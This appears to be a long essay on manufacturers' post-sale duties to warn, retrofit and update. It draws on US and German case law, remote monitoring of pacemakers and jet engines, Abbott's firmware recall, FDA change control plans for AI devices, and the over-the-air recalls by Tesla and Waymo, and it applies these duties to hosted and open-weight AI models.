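Courts have been stricter with aircraft makers. On 20 June 1956 a Venezuelan airliner crashed into the sea off New Jersey after one of its propellers began to spin too fast. The pilot could not "feather" the propeller (turn its blades edge-on to the air) to slow it. The evidence in the Third Circuit's *Noel v. United Aircraft Corporation* (1964) included 79 earlier cases of overspeeding, and in 73 of them the propeller would not feather. The propeller's maker, United Aircraft, had developed a device called Pitch Lock that limits overspeeding, but only for a different Lockheed aircraft. United argued that its duty ended when it delivered a propeller that the aviation authority had approved. The appeal court disagreed and upheld a finding that United had negligently failed in a "continuing duty to improve" the system.

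The Second Circuit was more cautious in *Braniff Airways, Inc. v. Curtiss-Wright Corporation* (1969). An engine cylinder had broken away before a crash near Miami in March 1958, and there was evidence that the engine's maker had known of such failures for eight months. The court saw no need to impose a duty to keep improving a product. It held that a maker who learns of dangerous design defects must remedy them or, if a complete remedy is not feasible, at least warn users and explain how to reduce the danger.

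*Bell Helicopter v. Bradshaw* (Texas, 1979) concerned a 1961 helicopter whose tail rotor blades met the standards of that year. Bell introduced a safer system in 1968, and the old blades failed in 1975. According to Boyle, the helicopter belonged to a Bell service station, which had to follow the company's service bulletins. Bell could therefore have ordered the replacement, or at least recommended it in terms that made the danger clear. The court held that once Bell had undertaken to make its helicopters safer, it had to complete that work by the reasonable means available to it.

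Smith quotes an opponent of the duty to retrofit who identifies three conditions that courts have attached to it. The danger must be too grave for a warning to protect people, the maker must be able to find the owners, and the maker must regain control of the product. Other formulations also accept control that the maker never gave up. Aircraft easily meet the first two conditions, since one failure can kill everyone aboard and airlines stay in touch with their suppliers. Control is harder to find in the cases. Bell clearly had it, but United had at most a continuing relationship with the airline, which is how the Michigan judges later explained *Noel*. The *Braniff* judges asked only whether a remedy was feasible.

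In 1994 a California appeal court went further, holding that a jury could find Badger Construction Equipment negligent for not trying hard enough to retrofit an old crane, even if the crane was not defective when sold. Badger had sold the crane in 1981 without a safety device that was then an optional extra, and made the device standard on new cranes in 1988. A worker was injured the following year. The Michigan majority feared this outcome, and few courts have followed the California decision.

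### The German duty to observe

German law requires a manufacturer to monitor its products in use even before it knows of any danger. It must collect complaints and also search for signs of trouble, for example in accident reports and technical journals. In 1986 the Federal Court of Justice considered the death of a man whose Honda motorcycle had become unstable at high speed while fitted with another company's handlebar fairing. The court held that the duty to monitor can extend to other companies' accessories, and that Honda's German distributor had this duty too.

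The same court set a limit in 2008. A care insurance fund wanted the maker of electrically adjustable nursing beds to pay for safety changes to beds the fund had supplied to patients. The court accepted that a maker may have to do more than warn if users cannot judge the danger, or if they are likely to ignore the warning and put others at risk. But the fund knew about the fault and was responsible for providing safe beds, so a warning was enough. The court left the cost of fixing faulty beds to the law of sale.

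The German test therefore depends more on whether a warning will work than on who controls the product. A nursing home warned by letter of a fire risk can unplug the bed, but a patient who cannot get out of bed depends on somebody else reading the letter.

### Smith's argument from proximity

The American cases mostly concern products that left the factory and did not report back. Bryant Walker Smith, then a fellow at Stanford Law School, argued that this was ceasing to be normal. Smith's word for the change is "proximity": the information, access and control that sellers now have over their products, the people who use them and the ways they use them. The argument can be set out in steps:

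1. The drafters of section 10 limited the duty to warn because a seller usually lost sight of its products. They thought constant monitoring too burdensome, and warnings after sale "invariably costly".
2. Network connections, customer accounts, leases and licence terms now keep many sellers in contact with both product and user.
3. A seller that receives error reports knows of more risks, or should. This makes the first condition of section 10 easier to meet.
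4. An account identifies the user, and a message costs almost nothing. The remaining conditions become easier too. Finding the last few users may still be expensive, but reaching most of them is not.
5. The courts that required a retrofit did so mainly where the maker had kept or regained control. A maker that can change its product remotely has that control.

Smith concludes that duties to warn will probably grow, and that a duty to update may follow.

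Steps 3 and 4 are hard to dispute for connected products. Step 5 is weaker, because the courts that found control were also dealing with a grave danger, and their decisions don't show that control alone would be enough. Court decisions have not confirmed the prediction about updates so far. Bexis lists refusals up to December 2025, but many of them concern forklifts, saws and firearms that the maker could not have altered remotely.

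Smith also suggests two ways around courts' reluctance to require retrofits. One is to treat an update as a new sale. If a company updates the software of a home security system a year after purchase, a court could judge that software by what the company knew at the time of the update. The other is to apply section 11, under which a company that starts a recall must carry it out with reasonable care. This duty would cover an update that amounts to a "virtual recall". In *The Coming Connected-Products Liability Revolution*, Peck (2022) also questions product law's focus on the moment when a product leaves its maker, arguing that a connected product never entirely leaves.

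A company's control over a device can also cause injury. *The Internet of Torts* (Crootof, 2019) examines what happens when companies use a network connection to alter or switch off a device. Some car lenders install a device that stops the car from starting within days of a missed payment. Drivers have reported being unable to take a child to an emergency room, and some cars shut down while idling at a junction. An update could also disable a fire alarm without its owner noticing. Crootof argues that contract terms and narrow readings of tort law protect companies from most resulting claims, and proposes new grounds of liability, including an implied warranty of "reasonable interference". This complicates a duty to update, because if courts required companies to send out fixes but did not hold them responsible for bad ones, users would bear the harm caused by rushed updates.

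### Objections to a duty to update

Judges' most common objection to imposing a duty to recall is that legislatures and agencies should decide. A trial concerns one injured person, but a recall affects every owner, and buyers of later products may end up paying for it. Smith concedes that proximity does not weaken this argument. Some legislatures have acted, for instance in the European rules on phone updates, but the courts' restraint does not help a person injured by a product that no statute covers.

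An Illinois court also warned that a duty to retrofit would make manufacturers ensure that their products, even old ones, always comply with current safety rules. Treating an update as a new sale partly answers this worry, because the company has then chosen to return to the product, but it does not help with products the company has left alone. For those, Smith, in *Planning for the Obsolescence of Technologies Not Yet Invented*, favours giving makers and regulators the legal and technical power to update a dangerously outdated product or, in an extreme case, disable it. That would remove the hazard, but Smith acknowledges that somebody has to bear the cost, and asks what it would mean for a poor rural family to lose its only car, however substandard.

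A duty to update may also discourage companies from building products they can update, since research and testing cost money and a product the maker could not update would carry no such duty. Smith replies that a lack of remote updating might count as a design defect. This is plausible for a car in which a software fault can kill, but less so for a toaster. Wil-Rich made a related argument in Kansas, saying that post-sale duties would punish companies for making durable machines. Smith answers that durability is not always good for safety, because new machines are often safer than the ones they replace.

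A company could also try to avoid the duty by not learning about faults, since section 10 applies only to risks it knows of or should know of. Smith thinks a company may have to make an effort to stay ignorant when users complain in public. Deliberately avoiding the evidence might even count as knowledge, by analogy with the criminal law on wilful blindness.

### The four conditions applied to AI models

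Suppose a developer finds that its hosted model often recommends a dangerous dose of a children's painkiller. It now knows of a substantial risk of harm, and it might have been expected to know earlier if there was evidence in its logs or complaints. It can identify its account holders, who probably don't know that the doses are wrong. If parents reach the model through a pharmacy's app, the developer can tell the pharmacy, much as Wil-Rich could have told its dealer. An on-screen notice would reach users who return, and an email would reach most of those who don't. Either would have to name the drug and the error, because nobody can act on a general reminder that AI makes mistakes. The burden of warning users is small compared with the danger. If a court accepts that the service is a product, which is not certain, the case for a duty to warn is strong. A warning alone would also be a strange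 response, because the developer can correct the answers itself. It has more control over its model than Bell had over its helicopters, so a hosted model is among the best candidates for a duty to update. However, section 11 would still rule out that duty until a regulator ordered a correction or the developer began one.

If an open-weight model has the same fault, the developer will probably learn of it from its own tests or from outside researchers, because it has no logs from other people's machines. It can identify the companies it has contracts with, but not everyone who downloaded the model or received a copy from someone else. A notice on the download page costs almost nothing, and a hospital that reads it can stop using the model or switch to a corrected version, though the hospital's patients will probably never see the notice. Section 10 would therefore support a public notice and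 direct messages to known users, but hardly a search for every copy. The German court's reasoning about the motorcycle fairing might add a duty to monitor popular modified versions, at least those the developer encourages. A duty to retrofit would fail because the developer doesn't control the copies. A developer could avoid this heavier duty by publishing its weights, unless courts accepted Smith's suggestion and treated the inability to update a dangerous product as a design defect.

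## Pacemakers and jet engines: monitoring from a distance

The buyer of a press or a cultivator may never contact its maker again, but a person with a modern pacemaker often has a bedside box that sends data to the maker's servers. These reports avoid the main weakness of warranty claims, which depend on somebody noticing a fault and complaining. However, they create new problems, because someone has to read the data and someone has to fix any faults they reveal.

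### How an implanted heart device reports home

A pacemaker sends small electrical pulses to a heart that beats too slowly. An implanted defibrillator can also give a strong shock to stop a dangerously fast rhythm. Both connect to the heart through insulated wires called leads. *Expert Consensus Statement* (Watanabe, Nishii and colleagues, 2026) gives guidance on monitoring these devices in Japan. Each device checks its battery and the electrical resistance of its leads, and records abnormal rhythms and any treatment it gives. Many models also measure the weakest pulse that will make the heart beat. A bedside transmitter or a phone app, usually within two or three metres of the patient, receives the data by radio and forwards them to the manufacturer's servers. Staff at the patient's clinic then log in to read them.

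Some data arrive on a schedule, while alerts go out when a reading crosses a limit. A red alert might mean that the battery is exhausted, or that the device has reset itself or given a shock. A yellow alert might mean that the battery will soon need replacing or that a scheduled transmission did not arrive. Watanabe and colleagues want clinics to act on urgent alerts within two working days. An international statement recommends one business day (Varma 2023, *Highlights from the 2023 HRS/EHRA/APHRS/LAHRS expert consensus statement on practical management*). Neither time limit amounts to an emergency service, although some patients expect round-the-clock monitoring, as *Remote Monitoring of CIEDs* (implanted heart devices) warns.

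Even so, remote monitoring finds problems much sooner than waiting for the next appointment. The TRUST trial randomly assigned 1,339 defibrillator patients to remote monitoring or ordinary visits. Watanabe and colleagues report that doctors picked up rhythm problems after a median of one day in the monitored group and more than 30 days in the ordinary-visit group, and that monitored patients made about half as many visits. In another trial, 5.0% of monitored patients received an unnecessary shock within 27 months, compared with 10.4% of the other patients.

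The manufacturer runs the servers, supports the transmitters and tells the clinic if a device loses contact. The clinic chooses the alert limits, reads the data and decides on treatment. The patient has to keep the transmitter plugged in and see a doctor about any symptoms. Varma writes that manufacturers should stay out of clinical care, and Japan forbids their employees to do the clinic's monitoring. Japan's health insurance pays the clinic for this work, at 2,600 yen a month for a pacemaker as of August 2024. The manufacturer therefore holds the data but does not pay the clinic to interpret them, whereas a car manufacturer pays the dealer to inspect a fault under warranty.

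Remote monitoring can overwhelm a clinic. Varma gives a minimum of three full-time staff for every 1,000 monitored patients, and notes that about half of the devices capable of remote monitoring never have it switched on. Bawa's *Data Deluge From Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices* examined 384,796 transmissions from 32,721 patients at 67 American clinics over two years. Reviewers dismissed 57% of the transmissions as repetitive or redundant before the clinics received them, and only 13% of the total contained a clinical alert. Clinics can reduce the load by turning off alerts that add no new information, such as repeated notices of an irregular rhythm in someone who always has one. Varma reports that with a core set of alerts, the rate fell to about one per patient per year and more of them needed action.

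### Missed alerts

Suppose a defibrillator detects a damaged lead on a Friday night and the patient dies the following Wednesday. If the clinic received the alert and nobody opened it, the family would probably sue the clinic or the doctor for negligence. American courts usually judge doctors by what others in their field do, so the one-business-day recommendation could be evidence against them. If a manufacturing fault stopped the device from sending the alert, the manufacturer may be liable even if it took reasonable care. If the patient had unplugged the transmitter, a court might reduce the damages or refuse them.

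Device manufacturers have two defences in the United States. When a doctor prescribes a device, the manufacturer can generally meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor, who must then inform the patient. The Supreme Court has held that federal law blocks most state-law claims over devices that went through full premarket approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), as pacemakers generally do. An injured patient can still sue under a state rule that matches a federal requirement, but such claims are hard to bring.

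That leaves clinics with much of the risk. Some practices resist remote monitoring because a constant flow of alerts could make them liable, according to Cardiovascular Business' *Protect Your Practice*. Smith worried that manufacturers would avoid learning about faults, and here the people who are supposed to read the reports are tempted to do the same.

Remote monitoring sometimes gives no alert before a device fails, because a daily check can only catch a fault that takes longer than a day to become dangerous. In March 2021 the FDA issued a safety notice about some St. Jude Assurity and Endurity pacemakers. It initially recommended remote monitoring, which sends an alert within 24 hours of the battery reaching its replacement level. But doctors described batteries that failed suddenly and completely without the monitoring catching them (Medical Xpress, 2021). One of them, Michael Cutler,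 said that monitoring was probably not enough for patients who depend on their pacemaker. The FDA later upgraded its notice to a Class I recall, its most serious category.

### The Abbott firmware update

In August 2016 Muddy Waters, an investment firm that had bet against St. Jude's shares, claimed that hackers could attack the company's heart devices through its bedside transmitter. Abbott bought St. Jude a few months later. CISA's *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017), an advisory from the US government's cybersecurity agency, describes flaws in the pacemakers themselves. An attacker could change a pacemaker's settings by bypassing the check on who was sending commands, or run down its battery by repeatedly waking its radio. Either attack required great skill, and the attacker had to be close to the patient.

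The flaws affected 465,000 pacemakers in the United States (Fortune, 2017) and another 280,000 elsewhere (ITPro, *Pacemakers get update after security flaw found*). No hacker was known to have harmed a patient.

Abbott sent a patch to the bedside transmitters in January 2017, and it probably reached nearly all of those in use, according to Qian, Channels and colleagues in *Radiofrequency remote monitor software patch update without cybersecurity implantable cardioverter-defibrillator firmware update*. The pacemakers were harder to update because, unlike a car parked overnight, they have to keep working throughout. From August 2017, patients could have new firmware, the software built into the device, installed at a clinic. A clinician holds a wand over the patient's chest for about three minutes while the firmware loads and the pacemaker runs in a backup mode at 67 beats a minute. The FDA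 classed the firmware update as a recall, although it advised patients not to have the device removed.

The update could also go wrong. According to the FDA's notice, reprinted in CenterWatch's *Abbott addresses pacemaker hacking fears*, the device had stopped working completely in 0.003% of earlier updates. At that rate, updating every affected pacemaker in the United States would disable about 14. CISA therefore told doctors to discuss the risks with each patient, taking account of the device's age, the patient's wishes and how much the patient depended on pacing. For patients who could not do without pacing, doctors were to consider doing the update at a hospital or clinic that could provide temporary pacing and a replacement pacemaker.

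Abbott released similar firmware for its defibrillators in April 2018. According to Abbott's *Clinical Update* (2019), doctors had updated about 406,000 pacemakers and defibrillators by late 2019, and 0.032% of the updates had caused complications. This affected about 130 patients, most of whom felt only discomfort. Saxon and Varma's *Rates of Adoption and Outcomes after Firmware Updates* (2020) reports that doctors had to replace 9 of 220,500 pacemakers and 8 of 196,800 defibrillators, or roughly one in 24,500 of each, because an update left them stuck in backup mode.

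Only 24% of the active devices had received the update, whereas coverage of the transmitters was nearly complete. A fix that requires an appointment can miss many people. Some of the shortfall was deliberate, because patients who depended on their pacemakers were less likely to get the update. Saxon and Varma considered waiting justifiable, since there had been no known attack. *The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices* treats the episode as a success, because the alternative was to replace the devices surgically.

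Delaying the firmware update also carried a risk unrelated to hacking. Qian and colleagues describe a 56-year-old woman whose defibrillator shocked her twice, two hours apart, the first time while she was sitting on her couch. Her transmitter had the patch, but her defibrillator still had the old firmware. When the transmitter connected and disconnected several times in a short period, the old firmware treated this as a sign of an attack and switched the defibrillator to backup mode. Her doctors had set it to act on heart rates above 160 beats a minute, but in backup mode the limit was 146. She had an irregular rhythm that could raise her heart rate past that limit without being life-threatening. This probably set off the shocks, but backup mode stored no heart recordings that could confirm it.

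Such resets affected between 0.19% and 0.30% of the defibrillator models concerned, and only devices without the new firmware. Most resets presumably did not lead to a shock, so this figure is not directly comparable with the replacement rate. But doctors who advised waiting in 2018 could hardly have taken it into account. The woman's clinic later asked its remaining patients to come in for the update, and 61 did so without complications.

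Some older defibrillators could not accept the 2018 update. *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices* notes that doctors could instead disable the devices' radio link, which removed the risk of a radio attack but ended remote monitoring.

A manufacturer can hardly avoid asking for consent when a patch could stop someone's heart device, but asking leaves many devices unpatched. A hospital that has tested one version of an AI model has a milder form of this problem. It may reasonably want to test the next version before using it, even if the developer is sure the new one is safer. And if the developer changes its hosted model while the hospital's software is still built for the old one, the combination may fail in a way neither has tested for.

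### Engine contracts by the hour

Many airlines pay Rolls-Royce a set rate for each hour a jet engine flies, and Rolls-Royce takes on most of the maintenance. Abbott is not paid by the hour for its pacemakers. Hourly payment for engines dates from 1962, when Bristol Siddeley, which Rolls-Royce later bought, offered "power by the hour" for a small jet engine.

A large Rolls-Royce engine has about two dozen permanent sensors for temperatures, pressures, shaft speeds, vibration and oil. The aircraft sends summaries by radio or satellite, typically from take-off, climb and cruise. Software then compares the readings with those expected of a healthy engine at the same altitude, speed and thrust, because even a healthy engine has a higher exhaust temperature on a hot day.

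Suppose one engine's exhaust is 4°C hotter than expected one week, 7°C the next and 11°C the third, while the other engine on the same aircraft stays normal. An analyst would check for a faulty sensor and then ask the airline to inspect the engine with a borescope, a thin camera that fits through a small opening. If the blades are worn, the airline can replace the engine at its home airport when a spare is ready.

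A maker that sells engines and spare parts separately earns money when a part breaks, but a maker paid for each hour an engine flies has to cover the repair. If a worn bearing costs $200,000 to replace at a planned visit but $3 million once it has broken up and damaged the parts around it, the maker saves $2.8 million by finding the wear early. Finding it early also protects the maker's income, because an engine in the workshop flies no hours. But taking every engine out of service as a precaution would be very expensive for a company paid by the hour, so safety is not its only concern, and aviation regulators decide which inspections are compulsory.

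Monitoring did not prevent problems with the Rolls-Royce Trent 1000, an engine for the Boeing 787. Turbine blades corroded and cracked earlier than the company had expected, and All Nippon Airways had several engine failures in 2016. In December 2017 two Air New Zealand flights turned back to Auckland on consecutive days after blades broke. Compressor blades were also cracking, for a different reason. In 2018 regulators ordered extra inspections and required some of the aircraft to stay within 140 minutes of an airport, down from 330. At the worst point, airlines had grounded more than 40 aircraft. Rolls-Royce estimated in 2019 that the engine's problems would cost it £2.4 billion in cash between 2017 and 2023.

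The sensors helped little because a small crack in one blade hardly changes the temperature or vibration of the whole engine until the blade breaks. The hourly contracts also work best when engines need attention at different times. Here many engines had the same defect, and there were not enough spare engines or workshop places for all of them.

AI developers often charge by use as well, but a customer usually pays as much for a wrong answer as for a right one, and pays again to ask a second time. Charging by use would encourage developers to find faults early only if the faults cost them money. Monitoring a chatbot may also mean reading people's conversations, which are more sensitive than data on an engine's vibration.

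### Approving changes in advance

The FDA had to approve Abbott's new firmware before doctors could install it. Reviewing every change this way would be slow for AI devices, whose makers may want to retrain them often, so in December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve predetermined change control plans. A company describes its intended changes when it applies to sell the device, and if the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes later without asking again.

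The FDA finalised its guidance on plans for changing AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. A plan should list the changes, explain how the company will make and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. The explanation covers the data, the retraining method, the required results, and how the company will deliver the update and inform users.

For example, a company might sell software that looks for signs of stroke on brain scans from two makes of scanner. Its plan might allow the company to release a version retrained for a third make, provided that the new version finds at least 92% of the strokes in a set of test scans and does no worse on the original scanners. If the company wanted the software to look for tumours too, it would have to submit a new application. A similar plan for a general-purpose chatbot would be much harder to write, because no set of test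 questions covers everything that people ask it.

An AI device that passes a test before release may still perform poorly in a hospital with different patients or equipment. In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in actual use. At the start of 2026 it had a procedure for approving changes to devices in advance, but no standard method of checking how the changed devices perform afterwards.

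*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them, about 6%, accounted for 182 recalls, most often because of wrong diagnoses or measurements. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and most of the recalled devices had not gone through clinical trials. Recall counts are a poor measure of patient harm, since a recall can be a minor software correction. They also leave out faults that nobody has looked for, and faults in the newest devices may not have had time to appear.

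Sharkey (2024), in *A Products Liability Framework for AI*, argues that the FDA should shift some of its effort from approval before sale to surveillance afterwards. While regulators are still learning what can go wrong, Sharkey expects lawsuits to supply some of the missing information, because injured people have a reason to come forward. The Supreme Court's rule on premarket approval limits such lawsuits over devices such as pacemakers. Most AI devices reach the market through a lighter review that does not block these claims, so the courts may hear about their faults sooner.

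## Tesla and Waymo: recalls carried out by software update

Abbott's firmware update reached few patients because each had to visit a clinic. A carmaker can avoid this problem with an over-the-air update, which sends new software through a network to a car parked at home. Unlike Abbott, the carmaker does not need a regulator's approval first. But the law still imposes duties once the carmaker knows that a car is unsafe. Recalls by Tesla and by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, show how those duties work when the repair is software.

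### The federal duty to recall

American courts mostly refuse to create a duty to recall, but Congress created one by statute for road vehicles. Under 49 U.S.C. § 30118, a manufacturer that learns of a defect and decides in good faith that it affects safety must notify NHTSA and the vehicle's owners and dealers. NHTSA can also make that decision itself and order the manufacturer to act. The next section, *Notification procedures*, requires the notice to describe the defect clearly, evaluate the risk and explain how to obtain the remedy. Section 30120 requires the manufacturer to repair or replace the vehicle, or refund its price less depreciation. The remedy is free if the first buyer bought the vehicle within the previous 15 years.

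Companies often call a recall "voluntary" when NHTSA did not order it, but a company that finds a safety defect must still give notice and provide a remedy.

The duty to recall depends on the defect, not on the kind of repair. It therefore applies to software updates, although Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has objected that "recall" is an outdated word for them, since no car is returned. A maker that rewrites steering software must report the defect, tell owners and send NHTSA regular counts of repaired vehicles, just as it would if it replaced a steering joint. If the repair seems inadequate, NHTSA can open an inquiry called a recall query. If a company included the same fix in a routine update without reporting the defect, the public would have no record that its cars had been dangerous.

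### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Autopilot combines Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, with cruise control that adjusts to traffic. The driver must keep watching the road and take over when necessary. NHTSA began investigating in 2021, after Teslas using the system hit parked emergency vehicles.

NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes, according to its *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). It set aside about half, for example because another driver was at fault or there was too little data. In 211 of the others, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle in its path. Those 211 crashes killed 14 people and injured 49. NHTSA found 59 crashes in which an attentive driver would have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact.

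On 12 December 2023 Tesla filed recall 23V-838, which covered 2,031,220 cars with any version of Autopilot. Tesla described the defect as controls that "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". Drivers were using Autopilot without watching the road, and the cars did too little to stop them, although the software worked as designed and no part had broken.

Tesla's update made the visual alerts more prominent and made Autosteer simpler to switch on and off. It added checks for drivers who used Autosteer away from motorways or approached traffic lights with it on, and it suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly did not pay attention. Tesla began sending the update that month, about two months before it began notifying owners by letter.

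In April 2024 NHTSA closed its investigation and opened a recall query, RQ24009, into whether the update was adequate. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that updated cars had already been involved in at least 20 crashes. NHTSA also tested cars with the camera that watches the driver covered, and found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. Parts of the remedy applied only if the owner opted in, and drivers could easily reverse them, according to the Associated Press (2024).

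Twenty crashes among two million cars in about four months are not enough to show that the update failed. NHTSA would also need to know how far the cars had travelled on Autopilot and how often they had crashed before the update. The camera test is better evidence because it compares the old and new software directly, though only in one condition.

According to NHTSA's *RQ24009 Open Resume*, Tesla had sent out other updates that seemed to address the same concerns but were not part of the recall, and the agency wanted to know why. If a manufacturer keeps changing the software while the regulator is studying it, the regulator may struggle to tell what effect each change had.

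NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions, including which jobs at the company involved evaluating human behaviour and what qualifications the people who did them had. In August 2024 the agency gave Tesla until the 28th to answer one of the questions, according to an NHTSA memo (2024). The agency has apparently published no conclusion since then, so the query still seems to be open more than two years later.

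### Completion rates

Over-the-air recalls reach a far larger share of cars than workshop recalls. By the middle of 2024, 94.4% of the cars in Tesla's recall had the update, and a year later 98.6% did, according to figures in Tesla's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2025). That left 28,633 cars without it, presumably because they were off the road or out of contact, or because their owners had not installed it. The US Government Accountability Office put the average completion rate for ordinary car recalls at about 65% in 2011.

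Part of the gap is due to the age of the cars. Most Teslas are fairly new, and owners of old cars are harder to trace and less inclined to visit a dealer. But age probably doesn't explain all of it, since an owner who only has to tap a screen has little reason to put off the repair.

A completion rate measures how many of the recalled vehicles received the repair, though, not whether the repair works. This limitation matters less for a mechanical part, because the maker can test the new part before fitting it. In Tesla's case, the completion rate is excellent, but NHTSA doubts that the remedy works.

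### Waymo and the school buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing while it picks up or drops off children, with some exceptions for divided roads. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began driving on too early after stopping for such buses. Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), explains how this happened.

Waymo had designed its software not to obstruct priority vehicles, including school buses. This caused no known problems until a release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, a car waiting behind or opposite a stopped bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and moved. Neither the old feature nor the new prediction method was obviously dangerous by itself.

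Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed a bus whose stop arm was still out. In October its engineers noticed that such events were becoming more common and traced the cause. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) shows that media reports prompted the agency to open an investigation on 17 October.

On 30 October a Waymo safety committee decided to release the fix before the next scheduled update. The company updated its cars in stages from 5 November and finished on 17 November, eight weeks after the first known case. On 2 December a more senior board decided that the problem required a recall of 3,067 vehicles, all of which Waymo had already updated. Waymo owned the whole fleet, so it had no other owners to notify. The recall filing lists 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

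The repair was very fast, but the cars kept passing school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations, five of them after Waymo had assured it that new software would solve the problem, according to The Robot Report. The Washington Times (2025) reported in December that Austin officials had counted at least three violations after 17 November, when the update was complete.

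In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the school bus incidents it had identified came after Waymo's software fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, and the public version of NHTSA's filing hides the total number of incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

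Most of the violations came after the fix, but that is weaker evidence that the fix failed than it sounds. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and nearly 51 more weeks passed before the query. If the fix cut the rate of violations by three-quarters and the fleet stayed the same size, those 51 weeks would produce as many violations as almost 13 weeks at the old rate, so most would still come after the fix. NHTSA needs to know how many stopped buses the cars met in each period.

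But even a fix that prevented three violations in four would be a poor remedy for a fault that endangers children. The update may also have cured the fault Waymo described, and the later incidents may have other causes. For instance, a car might fail to notice a stop arm hidden by a lorry. An engineer would call that a new defect, even though a parent watching from the pavement would see the car do the same thing again. NHTSA says it will examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

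### Floods and closed lanes

Waymo can also respond to a fault by changing where its cars drive. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit and drove on at reduced speed. The same day, Waymo stopped its cars from using fast roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). It recalled 3,791 vehicles while still developing a permanent fix. NHTSA accepted the restriction as an interim remedy but told Waymo to amend its report to describe the final one.

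Waymo's report on the school buses mentions no similar restriction, although the company could presumably have kept its cars away from bus routes for a few hours a day. The Austin school district had asked Waymo to stop operating while buses were loading and unloading.

Waymo's cars had more persistent trouble with closed motorway lanes. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six cars that drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix in April. Waymo restricted motorway driving, improved its tracking of planned closures and let the cars back onto motorways. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. In some cases the software had given too much weight to avoiding other hazards, and in others it may not have recognised the construction zone at all. Waymo restricted motorway driving again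 the next day. It installed new software on 3,871 vehicles between 16 and 29 June, and began resuming motorway trips on 25 June. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts this as the company's sixth recall.

The earlier update did not fix the problem. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) recounts from a later filing that Waymo's cars entered closed lanes at least eight more times between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo made another update on 6 November, but within days three more cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones. California then barred the company from its motorways, according to *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026). On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, one for closed lanes and the other because its cars did not always stay stopped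 when police directed traffic by hand. The recalls covered 4,488 vehicles, the entire driverless fleet, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

These repeated recalls show that a company can update every vehicle within two weeks and still need several attempts to correct one kind of behaviour. They are not evidence that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers, and the company says its cars have far fewer crashes that injure pedestrians.

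### How a regulator can check the repair

NHTSA has to judge a modern driving system from a sample of its behaviour, because much of the system consists of models trained on recorded and simulated driving, and nobody can list what it will do in every street scene. A mechanical repair is easier to check. When a maker replaces a weak bolt, an inspector can measure the new one and calculate what load it will bear. Software with fixed rules is harder to check than a bolt, but an engineer can at least read the rules.

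The agency can stage situations on a test track, as it did with Tesla's covered camera, or require the company to hand over data from the road. Road data can reveal rare failures, but only in large quantities. Suppose a repaired car wrongly passes a stopped school bus with probability p each time it meets one. If the encounters are independent, the probability of seeing no violation in n encounters is

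(1 − p)^n

If the cars fail in a fraction p of encounters, the probability of seeing no failures in n encounters falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. To be reasonably confident that the cars fail less than once in 10,000 encounters, NHTSA would therefore need records of about 30,000 encounters without a single violation. If 3,000 cars each met a stopped bus every other school day, they would reach that number in 20 school days.

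The calculation assumes that the software stays the same and the sample includes difficult cases, such as a bus on a bend or a stop arm in low sun. Waymo releases new software often, and its school bus fault came from a release that changed something else, so a clean record under one version is only partial evidence about the next. Regulators could ask companies to turn every past failure into a test and run all the tests before each release. This would catch an old fault that came back in the same form, but probably not a new one.

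Since 2021, NHTSA's standing general order has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems or driver-assistance systems such as Autopilot, and to report serious ones within days. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica. According to NHTSA's *PE26001 Open Resume*, Waymo told the agency the same day and filed the formal report five days later. The child had minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an investigation. Carmakers' early warning reports would not have arrived until the end of the quarter.

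However, the order covers only crashes, not near misses or traffic violations. None of the school bus violations in Waymo's recall report involved a collision, so the order would not have brought them to NHTSA's attention. The evidence came from video, a school district and Waymo's own monitoring. The crash reports also omit the distance driven, which NHTSA needs to calculate a crash rate.

Even the crash reports for privately owned cars are incomplete. Tesla mostly receives crash data when an airbag or similar device deploys, and NHTSA estimated that airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes. A damaged antenna or poor mobile signal can also prevent the data from reaching Tesla. NHTSA concluded that Tesla does not know of every Autopilot crash, or even every severe one.

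### A company's fleet and other people's cars

Waymo owns its cars and decides when and where they drive. It can detect violations through its monitoring even if no passenger complains, and it can take the whole fleet off motorways without anyone's consent. It also bears the cost of doing so, since a car that avoids motorways makes slower trips and probably earns less.

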